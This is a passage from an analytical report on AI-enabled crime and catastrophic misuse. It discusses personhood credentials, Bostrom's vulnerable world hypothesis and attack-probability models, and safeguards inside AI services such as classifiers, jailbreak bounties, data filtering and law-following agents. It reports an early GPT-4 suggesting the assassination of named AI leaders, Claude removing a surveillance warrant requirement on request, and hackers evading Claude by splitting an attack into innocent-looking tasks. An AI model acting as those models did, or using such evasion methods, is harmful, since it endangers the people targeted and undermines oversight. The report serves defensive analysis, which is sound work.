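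The marks are easily lost. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a marked AI video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. A fake can also be signed as genuine. Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates in 2025 after a photographer got a camera to sign an inauthentic image. More importantly, fraudsters won't label their fakes, so the marks help only if people learn to distrust anything unmarked. That would be unreasonable while most genuine pictures have no mark, and a live video call like the one at Arup would usually have none either.

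Proof-of-personhood credentials show that an account belongs to a real person without showing which one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues set out the design in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). An issuer checks each applicant, perhaps in person, and gives him only one credential. He can then prove to a website that he holds a valid credential, and the cryptography produces a different pseudonym for each site, so sites can't link his activity. A site that bans him can keep him out permanently, so his reputation there matters again.

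The largest private scheme, World, scans people's irises. It had verified more than 12 million people by mid-2025, which is a lot for a new scheme but a tiny share of internet users. In 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting data, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data. People can't replace an iris as they would a password if the data is compromised.

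Credentials can change hands, which weakens them as a safeguard. In 2023, traders were reportedly selling iris-verified World accounts from poorer countries for $30 or less. At $30 each, credentials for a network of 10,000 fake accounts would cost about $300,000, a serious expense, but a single credential would add little to the cost of an investment scam worth thousands. Captors in the South-East Asian compounds could also force the large numbers of people held there to hand over their credentials. And a credential shows only that somebody is human, which most swindlers are.

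*Identifiers for AI agents* would let a website or bank tell when it is dealing with software, and on whose behalf. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to make them visible and settle who is liable, because ordinary monitoring may not keep up with their speed and scale. He is mainly concerned with whether agents serve their users faithfully, but a victim of misuse has just as much need to know who sent an agent.

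In the most developed version, the company that runs an agent publishes a cryptographic key and signs each request the agent makes, and the website checks the signature. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests this way, and in October 2025 the card company Visa built a scheme for shopping agents on the same method. Adoption is otherwise patchy. A signature that names only the company reveals little about the user, even to a shopkeeper the user has defrauded. A signature that can be traced to the user would help the shopkeeper more, but it would also let companies compile a record of everything that person's agent reads and buys.

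A criminal can run an agent without an identifier, or have it use an ordinary browser and pass for a person. Websites could refuse agents without identifiers only if they could recognise them as agents. A criminal can also steal somebody else's identifier, much as the French-speaking activist stole API keys.

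## Attackers whom punishment cannot deter

The controls described so far all tolerate some failures. Banks refund cheated customers, and police who arrest a fraudster after his hundredth victim still protect the people he would have cheated next. But, as Schneier pointed out, punishing people afterwards works only if a society can tolerate the first offence, and convicting someone who had killed a million people would do little good.

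The threat of punishment may not stop him beforehand either. The thief in Becker's model loses his loot if he is caught, but a man who wants people dead keeps what he wanted even if the police arrest him an hour later. His expected profit is therefore

$$E = G - pF$$

If he expects to die in the attack, or doesn't care about prison, $F$ is zero and the chance of capture no longer matters.

### Easy nukes

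In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if such attacks had become easy. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and no private group is known to have ever had one.

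Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government closed physics departments, the students shut out would wonder why, and some would work out the secret. Scientists abroad would discover it anyway.

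After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might ban glass and seize batteries, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, the survivors leave the cities and live without electricity under strict surveillance. In the pessimistic one, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb was the scarcity of the right materials, not the energy required. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. In 1933, nobody could have been sure that scarce materials would protect the world.

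### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in moderation, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. The condition has three features:

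- *Limited preventive policing.* States can't find and stop offenders before they act reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- *Limited global governance.* States have no dependable way of solving problems that require them all to cooperate.
- *Diverse motives.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

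Misuse by individuals matters most for what Nick Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability. This is a technology so destructive and easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. His other types involve states with reasons to strike first, large numbers of people who each do slight damage, and accidents.

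A technology that is hard to use can still threaten civilisation if one use does enough harm. Suppose five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bomb of a few kilotonnes. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive that. If the same team could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation, and he would expect it to last only a few years. If bombs were easy to make, hundreds of people could each destroy a city without coordinating.

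Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He has no data for this figure, but argues that people vary so much that almost any act, however self-defeating, will be chosen by someone. He lists motives such as ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion and curiosity. Not all of these make a person undeterrable, since an extortionist usually wants to survive and keep the money.

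He calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He argues that general protection would require much stronger global governance and preventive policing, including worldwide surveillance in the extreme case. He doesn't claim that the benefits of these measures would outweigh their dangers.

### Attempts per year

Schneier's worry about the growing number of capable people can be made more precise by separating attempts from successes. If $N$ people are able to make a serious attempt and a share $s$ of them try each year, the expected number of attempts per year is $N \times s$. If a fraction $r$ of attempts succeed, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $T$ years is

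$$P = 1 - e^{-NsrT}$$

Setting $r$ to 1 gives the chance of at least one attempt. The table covers ten years. The share is an assumed yearly rate, unlike Bostrom's one in a million, which refers to people who would attack if they could.

| People able | Share who try each year | Chance of an attempt | Chance of a success if 1% succeed | Chance of a success if 10% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in a million | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
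| 10,000 | 1 in 2 million | 5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | over 99.9% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 million | 99% | 5% | 39% |

If a million people are able to carry out an attack, halving the share who are willing hardly changes the chance that at least one of them tries. But when successes are rare, it halves the chance that at least one attack succeeds, so reducing the number of willing attackers can still be worthwhile as long as attacks remain difficult.

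Bostrom is more pessimistic because he considers a technology that is already easy. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If devastation could take anything from one attacker to 10,000, with each factor of ten equally likely, then reducing the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 helps only if the number required lies between those figures. On a logarithmic scale, a halving covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten and the whole range covers four, so the risk falls by roughly 8 per cent.

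Attackers also differ greatly in ability, which the table leaves out. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson included these differences in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), assuming that an attacker must complete a chain of steps and that powerful attackers are more likely to complete each one. They found that a biological attack would probably come from a powerful attacker, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. But weak attackers can quickly become the likelier source as the number of steps falls.

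Suppose a state laboratory completes each step of an attack 90 per cent of the time and a lone individual 30 per cent. The laboratory is 243 times as likely as the individual to complete five steps, but only nine times as likely to complete two. If 100 individuals attempt an attack for every laboratory that does, laboratories account for 71 per cent of successful five-step attacks, but individuals account for 92 per cent of successful two-step ones. AI could therefore shift most successful attacks from laboratories to individuals by taking over some of the steps.

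### The historical record

Mass killings by private groups are rare, even among terrorist attacks. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, and only a handful killed more than a thousand people. The hijackers who killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001 used airliners, not advanced weapons.

Biological attacks are rarer still. Most of the Swiss life scientists in the project described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* thought the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that the tools had been available for years, with only one large-scale case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. So far, predictions that amateurs would soon be dangerous have not come true, and do-it-yourself biology has not produced a mass-casualty attack. *Synthetic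 Biology and Biosecurity*, which treats this threat as a myth, quotes a 2008 article that imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages.

States have done more with biological weapons. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Japan used plague to cause an epidemic in China during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union developed agents that were more virulent and harder to treat. This fits Sandberg and Nelson's result for attacks that require many steps.

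But few people had the means during the period the record covers, so the record could be reassuring because $N$ was small, because $s$ was small, or because most attempts failed. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

Airline pilots provide a rough estimate of $s$ by itself, since any of them could kill a hundred people or more. Investigators concluded that pilots deliberately crashed passenger flights in Morocco in 1994, in Namibia in 2013 and in the French Alps in 2015, where a Germanwings co-pilot killed himself and 149 others. Perhaps four more cases are suspected or disputed. If the world has had about 250,000 airline pilots on average since 1994, they have worked some eight million pilot-years. That gives about one such crash per three million pilot-years, or one per million if the suspected and disputed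 cases are included.

The model's estimate of one in a million is therefore not absurd, but pilots are an imperfect comparison. Airlines screen them, which should lower the rate. However, crashing a plane takes minutes and no preparation, and some of these pilots may have wanted mainly to die. An attack that took months of secret work would presumably tempt far fewer people.

### Skill and malice

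Amodei argues that people with the skill to release a plague rarely want to kill strangers, which implies that skill and malice are negatively correlated, but there are serious exceptions. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters, although he died before any trial. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found that engineers were heavily overrepresented among violent Islamists. Yet educated killers don't always use the most destructive means available to them. Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, posted or planted bombs for 17 years and killed three people.

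If the correlation is real, giving more people the ability to attack raises the risk more than proportionally. Suppose there are 10,000 experts, each with a one in ten million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. AI then gives the same ability to 990,000 other people, each with a one in a million chance. The number of people able to attack grows a hundredfold, but expected attempts grow almost a thousandfold, from one in a thousand years to about one a year.

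Most of the newcomers would fail. Suppose 30 per cent of the experts' attempts succeed but only 1.3 per cent of the newcomers' do, the figure for the five-step plot with AI. The newcomers would still cause about 43 times as many successful attacks as the experts, roughly one every 77 years compared with one every 3,300. These figures depend on the assumed willingness. If the newcomers were no more willing than the experts, their attacks would succeed about once every 770 years.

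The impulsiveness that keeps some violent people from becoming experts may also keep them from using AI well. In hacking, AI already seems to be making technical skill less necessary. Anthropic found that dangerous offenders now differ from others more in how they organise the work than in technical skill, which suggests that persistence still matters. In laboratory work, the biology trial found no clear sign that mid-2025 models let novices complete its central tasks. If later models can plan a long project and correct their users' mistakes, users will need less persistence as well as less skill. They would still need the wish to kill, and nobody has shown that AI makes that wish more common.

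### Is invention like drawing from an urn?

Some of Bostrom's critics think the urn misrepresents how invention works. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that it makes technological progress look random. Bostrom says humanity has avoided a black ball because it has "just been lucky", but Ćirković notes that luck is notoriously hard to prove. He thinks the urn works well in a philosophical thought experiment but is a poor model of the real world.

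Engineers develop, test and improve their inventions in steps, usually starting from existing technology. Ćirković infers that researchers could map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and avoid the dangerous branches. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to a driver faced with thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows roughly how they fit together. Directing research in this way would deal with the danger before anybody had to police the users of a finished technology.

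Bostrom can reply that he has already corrected the urn metaphor. In the same paper he imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, and balls tied together so that pulling one out brings others. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and cites laser enrichment of uranium as work scientists should avoid. He and Ćirković therefore disagree mainly about how much anyone can foresee.

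The map would also have to include technologies that nobody has yet invented, whereas a mechanic works on a machine that already has a design. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who call this impossible. That seems unfair if the map is meant to replace other protection, because it would fail if it left out the one technology that mattered. The map could also help attackers find dangerous technologies, and its makers would face Szilard's dilemma over whom to tell.

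Suppressing only the harmful branches of technology would also be hard. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the mathematician John von Neumann's 1955 warning that they are too intertwined with the useful ones to be separated. He thought attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years. Even a delay that short could be useful if it gave defenders time to prepare.

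Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group, and that totalitarianism helps create it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If heavy surveillance radicalised people similarly, it could create some of the attackers it was meant to stop. In the model, doubling willingness among 10,000 able people raises the ten-year chance of an attempt from 10 to 18 per cent. But Ćirković's example is fictional, and he offers no measurements of the effect's size. He presents both of his proposals as additions to Bostrom's and accepts that in an unlucky enough world something like total surveillance might be necessary.

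Nielsen also takes the hypothesis seriously, but questions what kind of claim it is. He contrasts it with the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He believed something like this for most of his life, and thinks many technology enthusiasts accept it without argument. The disagreement is over whether there are "recipes for ruin", his name for cheap, simple instructions for causing a catastrophe.

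Nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it is about all possible future technologies. A catastrophic invention would show that disaster was possible, but not that it had been nearly inevitable. Nielsen still thinks that evidence can make the hypothesis more or less plausible, and that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should make people cautious because each would have been hard to predict from first principles.

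Nielsen disagrees with people who are reassured by the Earth's billions of years of survival because they think any really easy catastrophe should have happened by accident. He argues that nature tries combinations blindly and has tried only a tiny fraction of them, while an attacker who understands the science can search deliberately. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium dust, each grain protected by a thin coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they knew enough chemistry, one of them could start a blaze that spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the example shows how such a danger might stay hidden but is not evidence that Earth has one.

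His most important correction is that no technology is dangerous by itself. Fire does less damage in a city with fire engines and building codes, and whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. How dangerous a technology is (the colour of its ball in the urn) therefore depends on which technologies already exist, and a society can change that danger by preparing.

### Progress as protection

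*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same point to defend political liberty and rapid progress. It argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes. Cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems could protect people from a biological attack without surveillance.

The essay then argues that if every black ball has an antidote, the world is safer when more people are inventing. Someone who draws one ball at a time survives only if the antidote comes first, while someone who draws two at a time also survives if both come out together. Faster invention also helps, provided the danger doesn't destroy civilisation at once. If an antidote would normally arrive 20 years after the threat, doubling the pace cuts the wait to 10.

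Attempts to hold back only the dangerous technologies may backfire. A ban on laser enrichment would mostly stop peaceful users, because nuclear power companies would obey it and North Korea would not. Careless regulation could also delay defences against dangerous technologies. A world government strong enough to enforce such rules would itself be dangerous, because it would have reasons to crush dissent, block useful inventions and develop weapons to stay in power. According to the essay, states have come closest to Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold, for example in the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of humanity.

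The argument about antidotes is weaker than the one about governments. It relies on every danger having an antidote. The essay's evidence for this is the power of technology in general and the huge number of harmless inventions, but there could be hundreds of millions of harmless inventions without one that protects people from a particular pathogen. A commenter on the essay also noted that an antidote has to be deployed as well as invented. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while a vaccine has to reach almost everybody. If the antidote that was 20 years away takes another five years to distribute, doubling the pace of invention shortens the period of danger from 25 years to 15, rather than halving it, and also brings the dangerous technology forward.

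Other commenters defended Bostrom against the charge that he recommends global surveillance, saying he mainly analyses when it would be necessary. The essay's author conceded some sloppy wording but stood by the objection. One defender argued that Bostrom's example of a biological black ball assumes that protective equipment won't save civilisation, because otherwise the technology would not be a black ball. The author replied that surveillance is then necessary only by definition. That is a fair criticism of using the definition as an argument, but it doesn't settle whether any real technology fits the definition.

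The essay also tries to estimate how rare black balls are. It guesses that humanity has made between 220 million and a billion inventions and discoveries without one. For that record to be more likely than not, the chance of catastrophe per 100,000 inventions can't be higher than about 0.03 per cent on the low count, or 0.007 per cent on the high one. This assumes that new inventions are no more dangerous than old ones, which is the point in dispute. Even a low risk per invention adds up if there are enough inventions, and the essay projects that people could be making three billion a year by 2200. At 0.007 per cent per 100,000, the chance of getting through that year without a catastrophe would be about 12 per cent.

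## Safeguards inside AI services

Safeguards inside AI services may stop an attacker who doesn't fear punishment by withholding the help he needs. In the model of attempts per year, they limit the number of people able to make a serious attempt and the share of attempts that succeed.

Google DeepMind's approach is to "block access to dangerous capabilities". As Shah and colleagues describe it, the developer first tests whether a model can do tasks that stand in for parts of a real attack, such as passing an exam on how to make a pathogen. If the model can't do them, it needs no special protection. If it can, the developer adds safeguards, and a red team, whose job is to attack the system, tries to get past them. A real attacker may try harder than an employee, so the red team gets advantages such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

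A red team can show how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but Shah and colleagues admit that researchers can't yet use this to estimate the overall risk.

### Training a model to refuse

AI models don't refuse dangerous requests unless developers train them to. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites a tester who tried an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Nobody claims that OpenAI meant to release that version.

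Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests after its main training. They give it examples of good refusals to imitate, or pairs of answers with the harmless one labeled as better. They also include ordinary requests that the model should answer, since a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

This training has a shallow effect. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that most of the effect comes from changes to the first few words of an answer, while the dangerous knowledge stays in the model. People therefore keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of phrasing a request that get past the training. Developers can collect jailbreaks and train the model to resist them, but researchers have worked on a similar weakness in image recognition for a decade, in more than 9,000 papers, without solving it.

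### Filters on requests and answers

Companies therefore add separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company built two such filters. Staff wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which allows a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. Claude used the list to write many sample requests and answers, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trained one filter on these samples to screen requests and another to screen answers.

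Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past prototype filters. They could win up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic tested a less strict version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, and 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent without filters. The filters increased the computing needed by 23.7 per cent. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

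In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system. It held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four entrants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told entrants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real offender would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although it could normally fix a weakness once it noticed one.

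*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that checks the model's internal activity for signs of danger. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of the calculation. It passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger filter, which assesses each answer together with the request, since some disguised answers look harmless on their own. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

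Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Serious breaches found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
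| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, but the evidence that protection improved is weaker. At the previous system's breach rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 breaches on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. Expert testers outside the paid programme also found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small and a large filter, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. All the paper's authors work at Anthropic, which sells the protected models.

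Even a successful jailbreak may not give an attacker the model's full help. When Cunningham and colleagues used two disguising methods on Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science exam fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other. Other methods may reduce performance less.

Even at a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent, a service with 100 million requests a day would refuse 50,000 of them. If one request in a million came from somebody trying to build a weapon, there would be 100 such requests a day, so at least 49,900 of the refusals would be mistakes. Honest scientists probably face more than their share of these mistakes, since the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the other filters did.

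### Tiered access and secure model files

Tiered access can spare some of these honest users. Shah and colleagues suggest that a company could offer the public a model without the dangerous ability and give checked users the full one, or give everybody the same model and require permission only to use the dangerous part. The checks would resemble those at a bank. The company would ask for identity documents, compare names with lists of known terrorists, ask what the customer wants the model for, and then monitor whether he uses it for that purpose. Bank customers have tried to evade such checks. When banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split their payments into smaller ones, until American legislators made this a crime.

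OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the "Critical" level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. The version it began to release in September 2026 refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Anthropic has likewise released its Claude Mythos models separately. It warned in its June 2026 system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

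Identity checks don't always reveal intentions. Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check on his credentials. An offender can also steal an approved customer's access, as the French-speaking activist did with API keys.

None of these safeguards helps if somebody steals the model's files, because a thief can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it without filters. Shah and colleagues recommend that companies give staff access only when they need it, and let them work on a model through tools that don't expose the files. Some newer chips can also keep a model encrypted while it runs, so that even an intruder on the server can't read it. But customers can copy some of a model's abilities without the files, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Refusals should make the dangerous abilities harder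 to copy.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers could instead keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant texts from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on open-weight models, which users can retrain as they like. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A keyword search flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms, roughly 8 per cent of the total. In the strictest version they deleted all of these, and in another they used a small AI classifier to keep some harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

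The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than chance on one test of knowledge related to biological weapons. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by retraining them on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. The protection still held after 10,000 training steps, while people had undone earlier protections within several hundred. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles broke a rival method that scrambles a finished model's dangerous knowledge, but had no effect on the filtered models.

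That is impressive for an open-weight model, but each retraining attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost something like $100 to rent. A well-funded group could try much harder. The filtered models could also use dangerous information if they were given it, for example through a search tool. Adding the scrambling method stopped this, but no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested survived retraining and supplied information together. They note that a person with such a search tool could read the texts himself, so the model might not add much. However, as Jasper Götting argued about chatbots in general, a model can help a great deal by putting scattered facts together.

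O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to the training data. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

It is unclear how well filtering would work on larger models or in other fields. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as open questions whether models that learn more from each example would need stricter filtering, and whether they could learn dangerous abilities from harmless texts. Filtering is especially difficult for hacking because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

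A company that keeps its model's files private could filter sensitive material out of the training data without depriving legitimate scientists of it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues propose a cheaper option, with a single filtered model that can consult a library of sensitive texts when a trusted user asks.

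### AI that refuses unlawful orders

All these tools protect against misuse by customers, and the company decides what to block, so they don't restrain a company or government that wants to misuse its own system. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", in which an AI system does more harm the more faithfully it serves a malicious owner.

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners order them to. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their owners and will commit crimes for them. The case for law-following agents is strongest in government. If they replaced officials who might have refused an unlawful order, they could refuse it too, which would preserve the accomplice check.

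Some critics think it would be simpler to hold owners responsible for what their agents do than to rely on agents that follow the law, since police could use AI to investigate too. But an owner who expects his agent to hide its crimes well has a reason not to ask how it gets results, and police would not investigate a government that controls them. A law-following agent, however, protects nobody if its owner can replace it with an obedient one, so a legislature or court would have to require officials to use law-following agents and check that they did.

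It is also unclear which law an agent should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, which O'Keefe co-wrote, lists the options: the law of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is based, or where the people it affects live. Legislators, courts, developers or users might make that choice. Somebody also has to decide which areas of law count, and whether the agent should follow a statute's wording or its purpose.

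Claude removed the warrant requirement from a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service at a contractor's request. A law-following agent might have refused if Malian law required a warrant. If Malian law didn't, the agent would have had no reason to refuse unless its developer had made it follow American or international law, but then a foreign company would have been deciding what Mali's government could do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* bases its case on laws that come from legitimate democratic institutions, but somebody would have to judge which institutions qualify. The paper treats obedience to law as a minimum that other safeguards would add to.

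### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that changes to a model alone cannot make it safe against misuse. Their example is a phishing email, which looks like any other email. It might mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model isn't given, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse legitimate emails too. They would put most of the defences outside the model, for example in the software that scans attachments.

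Shah and colleagues at DeepMind write that developers can judge misalignment by examining the model, but safety from misuse depends on how and where people use it. They still want safeguards in the model because some requests are dangerous in almost any context. Few people need complete instructions for a nerve agent, and a model can detect such a request without information about the sender.

A company's filters can also consider earlier conversations and what the company knows about the customer, and monitoring whole accounts can reveal patterns that no single message shows. The GTG-1002 hackers got past Claude by splitting their attack into innocent-looking tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but Anthropic detected them because of their sustained activity. These safeguards are part of the service and don't depend on the model itself being safe.

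The objection is therefore strong for phishing and for much of hacking, where the same text or code can serve honest or criminal purposes and other defences exist. It is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can screen out a new pathogen the way software screens email attachments. Guest and colleagues add a warning that applies to both cases: people may neglect other protection if safeguards give them a false sense of security.

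### Where blocked offenders go

An offender blocked by a commercial AI service can download an open-weight model instead. If every offender did so, safeguards in commercial services would achieve little, but research on ordinary crime suggests that many would not bother. West Germany introduced on-the-spot fines in 1980 for motorcyclists without helmets. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott reported in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (1989) that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986, apparently because a thief without a helmet was now conspicuous. Thieves could have brought a helmet or stolen something else, but most evidently did neither. Car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts fell.

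Displacement is often limited for other crimes too. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made crimes harder to commit. It found displacement in 26 per cent of the cases where researchers had looked for it. In 27 per cent, crime also fell in places or categories that the measures didn't cover.

These findings are less reassuring about determined attackers. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) found that metal detectors at airports reduced hijackings but that terrorists took hostages in other ways instead. Online offenders can also move elsewhere more easily than motorcycle thieves, as Archetyp's users did when their market closed. An open-weight model is free to download, though running a large one takes expensive hardware or a rented server.

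How much displacement matters depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose safeguards block a share $b$ of misuse, a share $d$ of the blocked offenders move to an open model, and that model gives them a fraction $v$ of the help they would have had. The safeguards then remove this share of AI's total help to offenders:

$$R = b(1-dv)$$

If safeguards block 90 per cent, and a quarter of the blocked offenders move to an open model that is half as helpful, $R$ is 79 per cent. It falls to 45 per cent if all of them move, and to 9 per cent if the open model is also 90 per cent as helpful. The first case may describe casual fraudsters, while state hackers are probably closer to the last. $v$ depends on how far open models lag behind the best commercial ones.

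An offender who leaves a commercial service also escapes its monitoring, a drawback of displacement that $R$ leaves out. For the lone offender in the earlier example, the risk of exposure would fall from 34 per cent back to 5 per cent. A company might therefore sometimes learn more by giving a suspect weaker answers than by refusing outright. Shah and colleagues suggest switching such users to a less capable model, provided it can't help them do large-scale harm.

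### What obliges firms to keep safeguards

A developer pays for safeguards but suffers only part of the damage if they fail. Guest and colleagues call one result the "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for a company to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Competition may make this worse, since customers can leave a service that refuses too many requests.

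The European Union has the strongest legal powers over these safeguards. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model files. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also covers the most capable open-weight models, but withdrawing one doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded.

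American law relies more on companies' own promises. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law lets companies choose most of their safeguards, so a developer's duties depend largely on what it promises. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could find that a company had quietly weakened its filters to save money or please customers. But the accord is voluntary, so no court could make the company restore them.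 It also doesn't apply to the Chinese developers who publish many of the leading open-weight models.

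## Protecting targets and supplies, and whether there is time

Nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Some researchers therefore want to put more effort into societal adaptation, which reduces the harm an AI ability does after it has spread. For example, a hospital can prepare to keep working without its computer network, and a bank can stop payments to scammers.

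### Avoid, defend, remedy

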